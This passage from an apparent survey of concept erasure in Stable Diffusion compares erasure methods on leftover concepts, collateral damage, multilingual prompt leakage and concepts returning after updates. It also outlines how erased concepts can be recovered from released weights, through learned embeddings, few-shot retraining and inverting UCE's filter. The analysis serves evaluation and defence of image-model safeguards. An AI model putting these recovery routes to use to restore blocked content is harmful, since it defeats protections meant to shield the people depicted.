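The loss that comes with greater resistance varies, however. ESD-u scored less than one point below ESD-x, although learned embeddings recovered the concept from it only about half as often. The figures don't show whether a gentler version of gradient ascent would have resisted recovery just as well.

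Erasure damages related concepts more. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then prompted it for similar ones, such as a tiger after erasing cats or a tree kangaroo after erasing koalas. They used CLIP to check whether each image matched its prompt.

| Method | Erased object still found | Similar objects drawn correctly | Erased painter's style still found | Similar painters' styles drawn correctly |
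|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

UCE preserves tigers largely because it has little effect on cats, the concept it is meant to erase. It compares better on styles, where MACE leaves about as much of the erased painter's style and does more damage to other painters' styles. UCE's poor results on objects may partly come from the set-up, in which Amara and colleagues redirected every concept to the empty prompt.

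Some of this damage may not be a mistake. A model that had never seen a cat might well draw worse tigers, and one that had never seen Van Gogh might have a weaker grasp of painters he influenced. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues raise the same difficulty with Edvard Munch, and they consider it unsettled how an ideal erasure of Van Gogh should affect the model's version of Munch's style. Without a model never trained on the concept for comparison, we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy is excessive.

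### Hosted models and released weights

Someone who types prompts into a website can't supply a learned embedding, choose a latent, attach an adapter or retrain the model. For that user, what matters is how the model responds to text, and a concept that survives in the weights does no harm if no prompt can produce it. The operator can also check every picture before sending it, and the user can't turn the check off. This is a good argument for suppression, which takes little compute and does little damage to other concepts. A deeper method would do more damage in order to block routes this user can't take anyway.

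UCE closes the text route more fully for some concepts than for others. With the varied prompts that Moon, Lee and colleagues wrote, the erased celebrity still appeared in 0.1 per cent of pictures and the erased fictional character in 3.4 per cent. The erased painter's style appeared in 36.3 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent in the original model. In the EMMA benchmark, long descriptions of everyday objects still produced the erased objects about a quarter of the time after UCE.

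Translating prompts was only a limited problem for UCE. On prompts in five European languages other than English, its rate for celebrities was still 0.1 per cent, and its rate for styles was 20.1 per cent, against 43.8 per cent for the original model. Translation mattered more for Ablating Concepts, which fine-tunes the model to draw an alternative. Its rate for celebrities rose from 2.2 per cent in English to 12.8 per cent in the other languages.

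Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a service would produce about a thousand pictures of an erased celebrity if it received a million requests for them. Hosted services also differ, and one that accepts a starting picture or a reference image, or lets customers fine-tune the model, reopens some of the routes that the argument assumed were closed.

An operator can also bring back an erased concept by accident when updating the model. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw erased concepts return after unrelated updates. In one case, a retrained model that should have drawn an airplane drew an automobile, one of the erased objects. They saw concepts return on at least one task each with ESD, UCE, MACE and another fine-tuning method, SDD.

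Suppressing a concept gives little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can use the learned-embedding or retraining tests to recover it. LURE needed only three pictures per concept. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this isn't even necessary, because the original model is also public. The edit matters more when a developer publishes only the edited version of a new model. TRACER would then have no original to compare it with, and nobody could directly compute the inverse of UCE's filter. But a user could still learn an embedding from a few pictures of the concept or retrain the denoiser.

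Not everyone who downloads a model wants the erased concept back. A company that fine-tunes a published model on its own product photos would prefer that the erased celebrities stay erased. For this user, UCE is one of the safest choices in the retraining experiments, even though it is one of the weakest against someone determined to recover the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when the concept returns this way, the developer who promised to erase it or the company that unknowingly brought it back, and they leave the question open. A developer who wanted to be sure would have to leave the concept out of the training data from the start, and erasure was meant to avoid that expense.
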